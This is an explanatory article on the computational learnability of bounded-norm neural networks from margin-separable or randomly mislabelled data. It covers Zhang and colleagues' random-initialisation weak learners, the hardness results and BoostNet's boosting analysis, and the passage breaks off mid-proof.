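# Learning neural networks from data separable by a margin or with randomly flipped labels

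## What margin, label flips and efficient learning mean

A neural network classifier is a function built from layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation, and sends the result to the next layer. The sign of the final sum is the predicted class. Training a network means choosing its weights from labeled examples. In the worst case, this is computationally hard for any training method, so any guarantee of success requires assumptions about the data.

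Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization*, studied two such assumptions. The first is that some network with bounded weights separates the two classes with a gap between them, and the margin measures the size of that gap. The second, weaker assumption is that such a network exists for the true labels, but some labels have been flipped at random, fewer than half on average. In both cases they proved that an algorithm can learn an accurate network in polynomial time if the network's depth m, the bound B on its weights and the margin γ are treated as constants. The running time can grow exponentially as m and B rise or as γ shrinks.

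### The learning problem

Each example is a pair (x, y) drawn from an unknown probability distribution, where x is a list of d numbers and the label y is +1 or −1. A learner receives n independent pairs from this distribution and outputs a predictor f. The clean error of f is the probability that the sign of f(x) differs from the true label y on a fresh pair. Learning to error ε with confidence 1 − δ means the clean error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

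In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) used the example of a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers by first searching every traveller to explain why both ε and δ are needed. If a rule that is right 80% of the time is good enough, ε is 0.2. But the training period might be unusual, say because the price of smuggled goods has just dropped, so the officer might not learn an adequate rule. If officials want to be 98% sure of getting one, they set δ to 0.02.

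Suppose the officer has N candidate rules, one of them perfect, and adopts any rule that agrees with every search so far. A rule with error above ε agrees with all n searches with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). After n = ln(N/δ)/ε searches, the chance that any such rule still agrees with every search is below δ. For a thousand rules and the values above, the officer needs to search 55 travellers.

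This count of examples is the sample complexity. The time complexity is the number of computing steps, which can be far larger because the learner also has to find a surviving rule. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of learning with the class of all C++ programs of at most 1,000 bits. About (1,000 + log(2/δ))/ε² examples are enough to pick a good program, but an exhaustive search has to go through 2^1000 programs. Learning is efficient when the numbers of examples and steps both grow no faster than a polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/δ.

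The difficulty of learning also depends on what the learner may output. A proper learner must return a member of the class it is learning, here a network of the prescribed depth and weight bound. An improper learner may return any predictor that a computer can evaluate quickly. The 2026 blog post *Computational Complexity of Binary Classification* gives an example in which the points are logical clauses such as "a or b or not c", over n variables. Each classifier in the class corresponds to one assignment of true or false to the variables, and it labels a clause positive if the assignment satisfies it. A proper learner for this class could find assignments that satisfy whole lists of clauses, which is an NP-complete problem. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and an algorithm for one would solve them all. An improper learner can instead store the most common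 label for each clause in a table, since there are only about n³ clauses.

The table works even if no assignment fits the data, so it is also an agnostic learner. Agnostic learning drops the assumption that some member of the class is accurate and requires only a predictor whose error is within ε of the best member's. This takes little extra data but can take much more computing time, especially for proper learners. Zhang and colleagues cite a result of Guruswami and Raghavendra on halfspaces, the classifiers that output the sign of a linear function. Even when some halfspace misclassifies only a tiny fraction ε of the points, finding one that misclassifies at most 1/2 − ε of them, which is barely better than guessing, is NP-hard.

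### The networks, and why a margin needs a scale

The class of networks in the guarantees, N_m, has a recursive definition. Inputs x have length at most 1. (Zhang and colleagues allow other pairs of norms for inputs and first-layer weights; the ordinary Euclidean length is the simplest case.) The one-layer networks are the linear functions with bounded weights:

N_1 = { x → ⟨w, x⟩ : ‖w‖ ≤ B }

An m-layer network is a weighted sum of activated (m − 1)-layer networks:

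N_m = { x → Σ w_j σ(f_j(x)) : every f_j in N_(m−1), Σ |w_j| ≤ B }

The activation σ takes values between −1 and 1 and is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input does. For the results on separable data, σ must also be odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z). Above the first layer, the bound applies to the ℓ1 norm of each unit's incoming weights, which is the sum of their absolute values. A layer can have any number of units within this bound, because replacing one unit with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, changes neither the function nor the norm.

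Zhang and colleagues concede that a constant ℓ1 bound may be too strict for some applications. They keep it because of a result in a companion paper, *ℓ1-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Lee and Jordan, 2015). That paper proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that no algorithm can learn such networks in time polynomial in the norm bound, even improperly, when the activation resembles the sigmoid or the ReLU, the two most common choices.

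A data set is γ-separable if some network f in N_m satisfies y·f(x) ≥ γ at every point. The value of γ is meaningful only if the sizes of the weights and inputs are fixed. Take four points in the plane, (0.2, 0.6) and (0.2, −0.6) with label +1, and (−0.2, 0.6) and (−0.2, −0.6) with label −1. The linear function that returns the first coordinate has weight vector (1, 0) and gives y·f(x) = 0.2 at all four points. No other weight vector of length 1 gives a larger margin, because the average of y·f(x) over the four points is 0.2 times the first weight. The weight vector (10, 0) makes the same predictions but gives y·f(x) = 2. Keeping the weight vector (1, 0) and multiplying the inputs by ten also raises y·f(x) to 2.

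Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David deal with this by fixing the weight vector's length at 1 and stating the margin together with the radius ρ of the data. Their bound on the number of examples needed to learn a halfspace depends on (ρ/γ)², which is 10 for these four points at any scale. In N_m, the unit bound on inputs and the bound B on weights limit the scale instead. These bounds also keep every network's output between −B and B, so γ cannot exceed B.

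For deeper networks B does more than set the units. Put four points at the corners (±½, ±½), with label +1 where the two coordinates have the same sign and −1 where they differ, and add a third coordinate of ½ to each so that units can have thresholds. No linear function separates these classes. Let σ leave values between −1 and 1 alone and clip everything outside that range. Writing a and b for the first two coordinates, the two-layer network

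f = σ(2a + 2b − 1) + σ(−2a − 2b − 1) + σ(1)

equals +1 at the two positive corners and −1 at the two negative ones. Its largest first-layer weight vector has length about 3.46 and its top-layer weights sum to 3, so the data are separable with margin 1 once B is 3.5. With B = 1, every first-layer sum stays between −1 and 1, the clipping never acts, and the whole network collapses into a linear function. No margin is then left at all.

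### Why the data must satisfy some condition

Blum and Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that training is hard even for a very small network. Their network has n binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, and each unit outputs one of two values depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Deciding whether any weights fit every example in a labelled list is NP-complete, even when the number of examples grows only in proportion to n.

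The proof translates set splitting, a known NP-complete problem, into a training set. Set splitting asks whether some elements can be divided into two parts so that no subset on a given list lies wholly inside one part. Blum and Rivest put a positive point at the origin. Each element gets its own axis, with a negative point one unit along it, and each listed subset gets a positive point at the sum of its elements' points. The two hidden units act as planes. At least one plane must cut off each negative point from the origin, and neither may cut off a positive point. A plane that cut off all the elements of a listed subset would also cut off their sum, which is positive, so suitable planes exist exactly when a valid split exists. Six extra points, in three further dimensions, rule out the other ways the output unit could combine the planes.

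This is a worst-case result about exact fitting with threshold units, and Blum and Rivest left the case of smooth activations open. Abrahamsen and colleagues later proved, in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, that finding weights with total error below a given bound is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem most experts expect to lie outside NP.

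The hardness depends on requiring a particular network. Blum and Rivest considered a variant in which the output unit computes the exclusive-or of the hidden units and the inputs may take three values. Training this network is still NP-complete, but improper learning avoids the hardness in this case. A single threshold unit that receives the original inputs and all products of pairs of inputs can classify the same data, and linear programming can train that unit in polynomial time.

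A margin requirement avoids the hardness result in a different way, because Blum and Rivest's hard examples have almost no margin. A first-layer weight vector of length B has entries of average size at most B/√n. Moving one unit from the origin along an axis therefore changes the output of a network in N_2 by an average of at most B²/√n over the n axes. To separate the data with margin γ, the output must fall from at least γ at the origin to at most −γ at each element's point, one unit along its axis, so γ cannot exceed B²/(2√n), however wide the network is. For fixed B and γ, only small instances of the construction meet the margin condition.

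### Randomly flipped labels

Requiring a margin at every point is a strong assumption, and one wrong label can violate it. The second assumption uses random classification noise, a model that goes back to Angluin and Laird. A pair (x, y) is drawn from the distribution as before, and then its label is flipped with probability η, the flip rate, before the learner receives it. The flips are independent, and η is the same for every x. The learner must still reach clean error ε, measured against the true labels.

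The flip rate has to be below one half. At one half the labels carry no information about the true rule, and above one half they match the opposite rule more often than the true one. Learning is still possible just below one half but takes longer, so Kearns and Vazirani, in *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, count a learner as efficient if its running time is polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η₀) as well as in the usual quantities, where η₀ is a known upper bound on the flip rate. The value of 1/(1 − 2η₀) is 1.25 when the bound is 10% and 50 when it is 49%.

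Because the flips are random, a learner can still reach error ε when the flip rate is far above ε. Angluin and Laird contrast their model with malicious errors, where an adversary chooses the corrupted examples and their labels. Kearns and Li had shown that, for very many classes, no learner can reach error ε once the rate of malicious errors is as high as ε.

Label flips spoil separability in the data the learner receives. If a network f separates the true labels with margin γ, then y·f(x) ≤ −γ on every example whose label y was flipped. In the noisy case, the distribution is therefore assumed to have been γ-separable before the flips.

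### The three guarantees

Zhang, Lee, Wainwright and Jordan presented a version of their 2015 paper at AISTATS in 2017 as *On the learnability of fully-connected neural networks*. The argument depends on three of its results, all of which are proper, meaning that the learner outputs a network in N_m.

The first result is about fitting the training set. If some network in N_m, with at least two layers, separates the training set with margin γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm BoostNet finds a network in N_m that separates it with margin at least γ/16. BoostNet uses boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one, and runs in time polynomial in n, d and log(1/δ).

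It follows that when the distribution itself is γ-separable, a number of examples polynomial in 1/ε and log(1/δ) is enough to reach clean error ε on new points, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The number of inputs d affects the running time but not the number of examples. This is similar to the result for halfspaces in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, where the number of examples depends on the margin instead of the dimension.

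The guarantee for noisy labels gives clean error ε at any flip rate below one half, again with polynomially many examples and steps, but under narrower conditions. Inputs and first-layer weights must use the Euclidean norm, and the activation must be either erf (the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve) or another function whose power series converges fast enough. The dependence on confidence is also worse, polynomial in 1/δ instead of log(1/δ) as in the noise-free bound. These restrictions come from the proof, which first uses the companion paper's improper learner to clean up the labels.

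Without separability, the same authors could guarantee only an agnostic learner whose running time is exponential in 1/ε². They showed that some exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. A constant margin replaces this dependence with an exponential dependence on 1/γ. They also proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that no algorithm with this guarantee can also run in time polynomial in 1/γ.

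## Finding a weak network by random initialisation

BoostNet builds its m-layer network from (m − 1)-layer networks, adding one per round. Each must do slightly better than chance on that round's reweighted copy of the training set. There may be no (m − 1)-layer network that fits those data well, so the algorithm that finds the network has to be an agnostic learner. Zhang and colleagues' learner makes a random guess at the network, improves it if possible, repeats this many times and keeps the best result.

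The learner minimises a weighted average of losses over the training set,

ℓ(f) = Σ α_i h(−y_i f(x_i)),

where the weights α_i are non-negative and add up to 1. If h were a step from 0 to 1, ℓ would be the weighted share of mistakes. A step is unsuitable here, because a tiny change in f(x_i) can then move a loss from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues instead require h to be L-Lipschitz, so that changing an output by t changes its loss by at most Lt. The function need not be convex. A typical choice is a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 in a straight line of slope L, and the steeper the ramp, the closer ℓ comes to counting mistakes. L has to stay constant, though. Under a cryptographic assumption, no algorithm can minimise the ramp loss in time polynomial in L, even improperly.

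### Guessing the weights of a halfspace

In the simplest case f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, and the inputs have length at most 1. Let w* be the weight vector of length 1 with the smallest loss. A random unit vector in d dimensions lands within distance ε of w* with a probability that shrinks roughly like ε^d, which is about one in 10^100 for ε = 0.1 and d = 100. But a vector far from w* can have nearly the same loss, because the loss depends on w only through the n numbers ⟨w, x_i⟩, and distant vectors can nearly match them.

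The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma lets us exploit this. Suppose we project n points onto a random subspace of s dimensions and multiply the result by r = √(d/s) to make up for the lost length. If s is at least 12 log(n)/ε², a bound that does not depend on d, there is a reasonable chance that every squared distance between two of the points changes by at most a fraction ε. Inner products are also roughly preserved, because ⟨a, b⟩ is half of ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − ‖a − b‖².

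We project w* together with the inputs and call its stretched projection w′. The vector rw′ gives nearly the same outputs as w* on all n inputs and lies in a subspace of only s dimensions. Since w′ has length close to 1, a random unit vector in that subspace falls within an angle ε of w′ with probability at least (ε/π)^(s−1). The algorithm does not need to construct the subspace, because a random direction within a random subspace is a random direction in the full space.

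Algorithm 1 therefore draws a random unit vector u in d dimensions and takes ru as its weight vector. It may run any polynomial-time optimiser from there, such as stochastic gradient descent, as long as the loss does not rise and the vector's length stays within r. It does this T times and outputs the best vector. Theorem 1 shows that if T is (2n + 4)(π/ε)^(s−1) log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most 6εL above that of w*. Half of the 6εL comes from the projection and half from the angle between u and w′.

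This removes d from the number of draws. But s contains log n, so the number of draws is n raised to a power of order log(1/ε)/ε², and at ε = 0.1 that power is above 4,000. The output can also have length r, which is well over the permitted 1, and the argument works only for Euclidean lengths.

A better projection would not help much. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) completed the proof that the smallest dimension that suffices for every set of n points is of order log(2 + ε²n)/ε², or d or n − 1 if either is smaller. The lower bound, due to Larsen and Nelson and to Alon and Klartag, holds even for nonlinear maps. For fixed ε and large n and d, the bound is still of order log n, so any method that preserves all the distances for every set of n points needs a dimension of at least that order. The alternative is to work with fewer points.

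### Guessing outputs on a small sample

Algorithm 2 uses only k training points at a time and guesses the outputs of w* on them instead of guessing w* itself. One repetition goes as follows.

1. Draw k points from the training set, picking point i with probability α_i each time.
2. Draw k numbers u_1, …, u_k uniformly from the interval between −1 and 1, as guesses for the outputs of w* on the k points.
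3. Find the weight vector v of norm at most 1 that minimises the sum of (⟨v, x_j⟩ − u_j)² over the k points.
4. If desired, improve v with any polynomial-time optimiser that keeps the norm within 1 and does not raise the loss.

After T repetitions, the algorithm outputs the vector with the smallest loss on the full training set. Step 3 is a convex problem, solvable in polynomial time, and does not use the labels. The algorithm uses them only to improve a vector in step 4 and to compare losses.

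A guess is good if every u_j is within ε/2 of the true output of w* at that point. The acceptable values of each u_j form an interval of length ε, or at least ε/2 if the true output is near the edge of the range. The whole range has length 2, so each u_j is acceptable with probability at least ε/4. The k values are independent, so the guess is good with probability at least (ε/4)^k, which doesn't depend on n or d.

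If the guess is good, w* fits the guessed numbers on the k points with a root-mean-square error of at most ε/2. The least-squares solution v fits them at least as well, so the outputs of v and w* differ by at most ε in root mean square. Since h is L-Lipschitz, the average loss of v on these points exceeds that of w* by at most εL.

The loss on k points must also be close to the loss on the full training set. The difference is bounded using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can correlate with random signs. In the Euclidean case, with k = 1/ε², with probability at least 1/5 the two losses differ by at most 5εL for all weight vectors at once. Comparing v with w* uses this bound once for each, which adds 10εL to the excess loss.

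By Theorem 2, after T = 5(4/ε)^k log(1/δ) repetitions, the output has a loss at most 11εL above the minimum, with probability at least 1 − δ. Its norm is at most 1, so the learner is proper. If the inputs are bounded in an ℓ_q norm, with q between 2 and infinity, and the weights in the dual norm, the same result holds with k = (q − 1)/ε², or k = 2 log(d)/ε² when q is infinite. A larger sample represents the training set better, but each extra point divides the chance of a good guess by 4/ε.

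### Adding layers

In a two-layer network, the output is a weighted sum of activated hidden units. If the outputs of the right hidden units on the k points were known, finding the top-layer weights would be another least-squares problem. Those outputs are not known, so Algorithm 3 builds s one-layer networks, guessing k outputs for each and fitting weights to them. It then guesses k outputs between −B and B for the whole network and fits the top-layer weights to these, keeping the sum of the weights' absolute values at most B. For a deeper network, it uses the same procedure to build each hidden unit as a network one layer shallower.

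The best network in N_m might have millions of hidden units, each needing its own k guesses. The Maurey–Barron–Jones lemma limits how many of these units the algorithm has to imitate. Let v be a weighted average of any number of vectors, each of length at most b. Then some weighted average of only s of them lies within b/√s of v. If we draw s of the vectors independently, using the weights as probabilities, their plain average has expected value v and an expected squared distance from v of at most b²/s, so at least one choice must come that close.

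Here each vector contains one activated unit's outputs on the k points. Those outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the vector's length is at most √k. With s = 1/ε² units per layer, the algorithm can approximate the best network on these points to within a root-mean-square error of εB, however wide that network is.

All the guesses must succeed together. A two-layer network requires k guesses for each of its s hidden units and k more for its output, or k(s + 1) in total. An m-layer network requires K = k(1 + s + … + s^(m−1)) guesses. Theorem 3 sets k = q/ε² and s = 1/ε² and uses 5(4/ε)^K log(1/δ) repetitions, so each additional layer multiplies the exponent K by about 1/ε². The resulting network belongs to N_m, and with probability at least 1 − δ its loss is at most (2m + 9)εLB^m above the minimum.

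### The size of the constant

These running times are polynomial in n and d because the number of repetitions does not depend on either, but that number is enormous. For a two-layer target with B = 1, margin γ = 0.1 and Euclidean norms, and a loss with L = 1, BoostNet needs one-layer networks whose loss is within γ/(2B) = 0.05 of the minimum. Theorem 2 gives this accuracy if 11ε = 0.05, so ε is 1/220. The sample size k is then 220² = 48,400, and 4/ε is 880. Each boosting round therefore takes about 880^48,400 restarts, or 10^142,500. The setting of k in Theorem 3 would double the exponent.

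Zhang and colleagues point out that an exhaustive grid search over weight vectors takes about as long as random initialisation unless the number of inputs, d, is much larger than (L/ε)², which is 48,400 in this example.

The bound applies even to data that are easy to separate. The two-layer network in the previous section separated the four corners of a square with margin 1 and B = 3.5, which gives ε = 1/269.5. Algorithm 2 would then sample more than 72,000 points from this four-point data set.

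Deeper targets require far more restarts. For a three-layer target, again with B = 1 and γ = 0.1, BoostNet needs two-layer weak networks. Theorem 3 gives the required accuracy at ε = 1/260, and the number of restarts then has more than 27 billion digits.

The algorithm is impractical with these settings. Zhang and colleagues call their bounds "likely conservative" for real data, and in their own experiment they used k = 10 and a single restart per boosting round. At ε = 1/220, the proof gives one guess on ten points a success probability of about 4 in 10^30, so the experiment did not work because of the event that the proof relies on. It probably worked because boosting can use any network that does slightly better than chance, whereas the proof requires one that nearly matches the best network's outputs on every sampled point.

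How often random guessing succeeds in practice depends on where the guesses start. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of noisy copies that were more accurate on a task than the original model rose steadily with model size. They then kept the best copies, usually 50, and combined their answers by vote. With equal training compute, this mostly matched or beat standard methods for further training, including reinforcement learning, although part of the gain came from better-formatted answers. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar search with 300 noisy copies per model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For 12 of 18 models, the search found weights that still did better on held-out questions.

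These searches start from weights that gradient descent has already trained. When Gan and Isola made 1,000 guesses by adding random noise to the weights of a small untrained network, its predictions barely changed and good solutions were far away. BoostNet's weak learner has no pretrained starting point, so these results give little reason to expect random guessing to work there.

### Why no algorithm can be polynomial in 1/ε

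Proposition 1 shows that the dependence on 1/ε cannot be made polynomial, even for halfspaces. It assumes that RP ≠ NP, meaning that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Let h be the ramp with L = 1, and let inputs and weights have length at most 1. Then no randomised algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n, d and 1/ε can find, with probability at least 1/2, a weight vector whose loss is within ε of the minimum.

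The proof turns a logic puzzle, MAX-2-SAT, into a training set. The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and d clauses, each of the form "a and b" where a and b are variables or their negations, and the task is to find the largest number of clauses that can hold at once. (The usual version has "or" in place of "and". A clause "a or b" is true exactly when one of "a and b", "a and not b" and "not a and b" is, so the two versions are equally hard.)

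Each variable becomes a vector with one coordinate per clause. The coordinate is 1/√d if the variable appears in the clause, −1/√d if its negation does, and 0 otherwise. A reference vector has 1/√d in every coordinate. The training set contains these n + 1 vectors and their negatives. For now, the loss is the simpler function min{0, ⟨w, x⟩}. Each vector and its negative together contribute −|⟨w, x⟩| to the total loss, so minimising the total means finding the unit vector w that maximises the sum of |⟨w, x⟩| over the n + 1 vectors.

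That largest sum equals the length of the longest vector we can get by adding the n + 1 vectors, each with a plus or minus sign. The signs encode an assignment in which a variable is true if its sign matches the reference vector's. If a clause holds, the three contributions to its coordinate have the same sign and add up to 3/√d in size. If it fails, two of them cancel and 1/√d remains. The squared length is therefore 1 + 8S/d, where S is the number of clauses that hold.

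For the two clauses "a and b" and "a and not b", the reference vector and the vector for a are both (1, 1)/√2, and the vector for b is (1, −1)/√2. The three vectors sum to (3, 1)/√2, which has squared length 5. This equals 1 + 8/2, so one clause holds, and no assignment can satisfy both.

One more satisfied clause raises the squared length by 8/d. Since the length is at most 3, it rises by more than 1/d. Computing the average loss to within about 1/(2nd) therefore gives the answer to the puzzle. To replace min{0, ⟨w, x⟩} with the ramp, Zhang and colleagues add one coordinate and two heavily weighted points. These shift the other points' inputs to the upper bend of the ramp, where the ramp has the same shape as min{0, ⟨w, x⟩}. The replacement loses a factor of 26 in accuracy.

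The reduction needs ε to shrink roughly like 1/(nd), so it does not conflict with an algorithm that is polynomial at any fixed ε. It also falls well short of showing that Algorithm 2 is optimal. When the number of clauses is proportional to n, 1/ε is of order n². Even if MAX-2-SAT takes time exponential in n in this case, the reduction rules out only running times whose exponent grows more slowly than 1/√ε, whereas the exponent in Theorem 2 grows like 1/ε², up to a logarithm.

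For a closely related problem, the exponent 1/ε² does appear to be necessary. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, studied fitting a single ReLU, a unit that outputs max(0, ⟨w, x⟩), under squared loss. Their algorithm also uses a small sample, of about 1/ε² points. For each subset of these points on which the unit could be active, it solves a convex problem, and it keeps the best fit. They proved that no proper learner, which must output a ReLU, can have an exponent that grows more slowly than 1/ε². The proof relies on a new assumption, that approximating the densest subgraph with a given number of vertices takes exponential time. An improper learner, which can output other functions, needs an exponent of only about 1/ε.

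Other proper learners use the data to shrink the search space instead of guessing blindly. In *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019) compare the learner's mistakes with the best γ-margin error, which counts a point as an error unless the halfspace classifies it correctly with a margin above γ. A halfspace with a margin on most points must have a sizeable component along the few directions in which the inputs vary most. Their algorithm guesses that component, then uses the points it still misclassifies to guess a correction. It avoids a running time exponential in 1/ε by accepting an error of 1.01 times the best margin error plus ε. The exponent in its running time is about 1/γ², which is nearly optimal for proper learners.

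Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, assume Gaussian inputs and no margin. They fit a polynomial to the labels, keep the directions in which the polynomial varies most, and exhaustively search the subspace spanned by those directions for a halfspace. Even with Gaussian inputs, the running time still has 1/ε² in the exponent. Earlier work showed that statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data distribution, need about d^(1/ε²) time.

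| Learner | Setting | Guarantee | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Halfspace, bounded inputs, 1-Lipschitz loss | Smallest loss + ε | poly(n, d) · (1/ε)^O(1/ε²) |
| Goel and colleagues | Single ReLU, bounded weights, squared loss | Smallest loss + ε | poly(n, d) · 2^O(1/ε²) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Halfspace, bounded inputs | 1.01 × smallest γ-margin error + ε | poly(d/ε) · 2^Õ(1/γ²) |
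| Tikhonov and Vasilyan | Halfspace, Gaussian inputs | Smallest error + ε | d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5) |

(The symbol Õ hides logarithmic factors.)

Fixing the size of the network, including its number of inputs, is another way to reach polynomial time. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) gave an algorithm that finds the exact optimum for ReLU networks of constant size in which each hidden unit feeds at most one other unit. Zhang and colleagues instead fix the accuracy and let the number of inputs grow. This works for BoostNet because its weak learner only needs accuracy γ/(2B), however small the final error has to be.

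## Boosting weak networks into one that separates the data

BoostNet needs only a weak learner of fixed accuracy because boosting combines the weak learner's networks into a far more accurate one. The idea goes back to Schapire's 1990 proof that an algorithm can turn any learner that does slightly better than guessing on every distribution into an accurate one. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (2026) restates the bound on total running time, which is polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ), the weak learner's running time and the inverse of its advantage over guessing. BoostNet needs more training examples for a smaller ε, but the number of boosting rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of examples.

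BoostNet uses AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995. AdaBoost keeps a weight on every training example. In each round it finds a predictor that beats random guessing on the weighted examples, adds it to a running sum with a voting coefficient, and shifts weight towards the examples that this predictor got wrong. This works only if a predictor that beats random guessing exists in every round.

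### A margin guarantees a useful hidden unit

Let α_1, …, α_n be any non-negative weights on the examples that add up to 1. The edge of a network g in N_(m−1) is the weighted average

Σ α_i y_i σ(g(x_i)),

which lies between −1 and 1 and is 0 for random guessing. If σ(g) only takes the values +1 and −1, an edge of e means a weighted error rate of (1 − e)/2, so a network with edge 0.1 is wrong 45% of the time.

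Suppose the network f = Σ w_j σ(f_j) in N_m separates the data with margin γ. We can assume that every w_j is non-negative, because σ is odd and reversing the signs of both w_j and f_j changes nothing. Averaging y_i f(x_i) ≥ γ over the examples gives

γ ≤ Σ_i α_i y_i f(x_i) = Σ_j w_j · (edge of f_j).

The weights w_j add up to at most B. If every edge were below γ/B, the right-hand side would be below γ, so at least one f_j has an edge of γ/B or more. This f_j can depend on the weighting.

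BoostNet needs only this direction, but the converse also holds, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. Imagine a game in which one player picks a weighting α of the examples and the other picks a mixture of hidden units, with non-negative weights v_j that add up to 1. The payoff is the mixture's edge. According to the theorem, it makes no difference who moves first:

min over α of max over j of (edge of f_j) = max over v of min over i of y_i Σ_j v_j σ(f_j(x_i)).

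(The basic theorem covers finitely many units. It extends to all of N_(m−1) because the possible outputs on n points form a closed and bounded set.)

The left-hand side is the best edge under the worst weighting, and the right-hand side is the largest margin of any mixture. If the left-hand side is at least γ/B, some mixture has margin γ/B, and multiplying its weights by B gives a network in N_m with margin γ. The data are therefore γ-separable exactly when, for every weighting, some network in N_(m−1) has an edge of at least γ/B.

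Shalev-Shwartz and Singer, in *On the Equivalence of Weak Learnability and Linear Separability*, prove the same equivalence differently, using Fenchel duality. They also point out that both properties are fragile. If one input appears twice with opposite labels, a weighting that puts 1/2 on each copy gives every predictor an edge of zero.

The four corners of the square from the first section show the equivalence at work. The network that separated them had three hidden units, each with output +1 or −1 at every corner:

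- Unit 1, σ(2a + 2b − 1), is wrong only at (−½, −½).
- Unit 2, σ(−2a − 2b − 1), is wrong only at (½, ½).
- Unit 3, σ(1), always outputs +1 and is wrong at both negative corners.

If a weighting puts p on (½, ½), q on (−½, −½) and r on the two corners labeled negative together, the three units have edges p − q + r, q − p + r and p + q − r. These edges add up to p + q + r = 1, so the largest is always at least 1/3. The worst weighting is p = q = r = 1/3, where all three edges equal 1/3. A mixture that gives each unit a weight of 1/3 also has a margin of exactly 1/3 at all four corners.

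### The steps of BoostNet

BoostNet starts from f_0 = 0 and repeats four steps for t = 1, …, T.

1. Give example i a weight α_i proportional to exp(−y_i f_(t−1)(x_i)), scaled so that the weights add up to 1. In the first round they are all equal.
2. Run the agnostic learner to find a network g_t in N_(m−1) whose loss Σ α_i σ(−y_i g_t(x_i)) is within γ/(2B) of the minimum.
3. Let e_t be the edge of g_t, or 1/2 if the edge is larger than that, and set the voting coefficient c_t = ½ ln((1 + e_t)/(1 − e_t)).
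4. Set f_t = f_(t−1) + c_t σ(g_t).

At the end, BoostNet multiplies f_T by B/(c_1 + … + c_T). The top-layer weights then add up to B, and every hidden unit applies σ to a network in N_(m−1), so the output belongs to N_m.

Since σ is odd, the loss in step 2 is the negative of the edge. Some network has an edge of at least γ/B, so the minimum loss is at most −γ/B, and g_t has an edge of at least γ/(2B). The weak learner therefore needs only constant accuracy. If each call fails with probability at most δ/T, the probability of any failure in T rounds is at most δ. Meeting this requirement multiplies the number of restarts by only a logarithmic factor.

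The pseudocode that Zhang and colleagues printed instead puts σ around f_(t−1) in the weights and adds g_t itself in step 4. With m = 2 every g_t is linear, so the result would be a linear function, which cannot separate the four corners. Their proof is for the steps above.

The following run on the four corners uses a weak learner that always returns the best of the three units, taking the first if two are tied.

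| Round | Weight on (½, ½) | Weight on (−½, −½) | Weight on each negative corner | Edges of units 1, 2, 3 | Unit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 |

Unit 1 is wrong at (−½, −½), so in round 2 that point has half of the total weight and unit 1's edge is zero. Unit 2 has an edge of 2/3, which step 3 reduces to 1/2. All three coefficients are therefore ½ ln 3, or about 0.55, and after three rounds f_3 is proportional to the sum of the three units, which is the network we started from. Rescaling it with B = 3.5 gives a margin of 3.5/3, or about 1.17.

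In round 4 the weights are back at their starting values, and the cycle repeats. *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies, 2007) reports that such cycles are common when AdaBoost has few training examples.

### Why every point reaches margin γ/16

By Theorem 4(a), with probability at least 1 − δ, every training point has a margin of at least γ/16 after T = ⌈16B² ln(n + 1)/γ²⌉ rounds. The proof tracks the average of exp(−y_i f_t(x_i)) over the training set, which starts at 1 and is large if any point is badly misclassified.

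Round t multiplies the average by

Z_t = Σ α_i exp(−c_t y_i σ(g_t(x_i))).

Schapire and Singer (1999), in *Improved Boosting Algorithms Using Confidence-rated Predictions*, bound this factor for predictors with any output between −1 and 1. BoostNet needs that generality, because its hidden units are not limited to +1 and −1. The exponential function is convex, so for any u between −1 and 1,

exp(−cu) ≤ ½(1 + u)exp(−c) + ½(1 − u)exp(c).

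Averaging over the examples puts the edge in place of u, and the coefficient from step 3 then gives

Z_t ≤ √(1 − e_t²) ≤ exp(−e_t²/2).

After T rounds the average is at most exp(−½Σe_t²). It is an average of n positive terms, so no single term exceeds n times this value. Taking logarithms, every training point satisfies

y_i f_T(x_i) ≥ ½Σe_t² − ln n.

Rescaling multiplies this by B and divides it by the sum of the coefficients. Each coefficient c_t is at most 2e_t, because step 3 keeps e_t at or below 1/2. The margin of the final network is therefore at least

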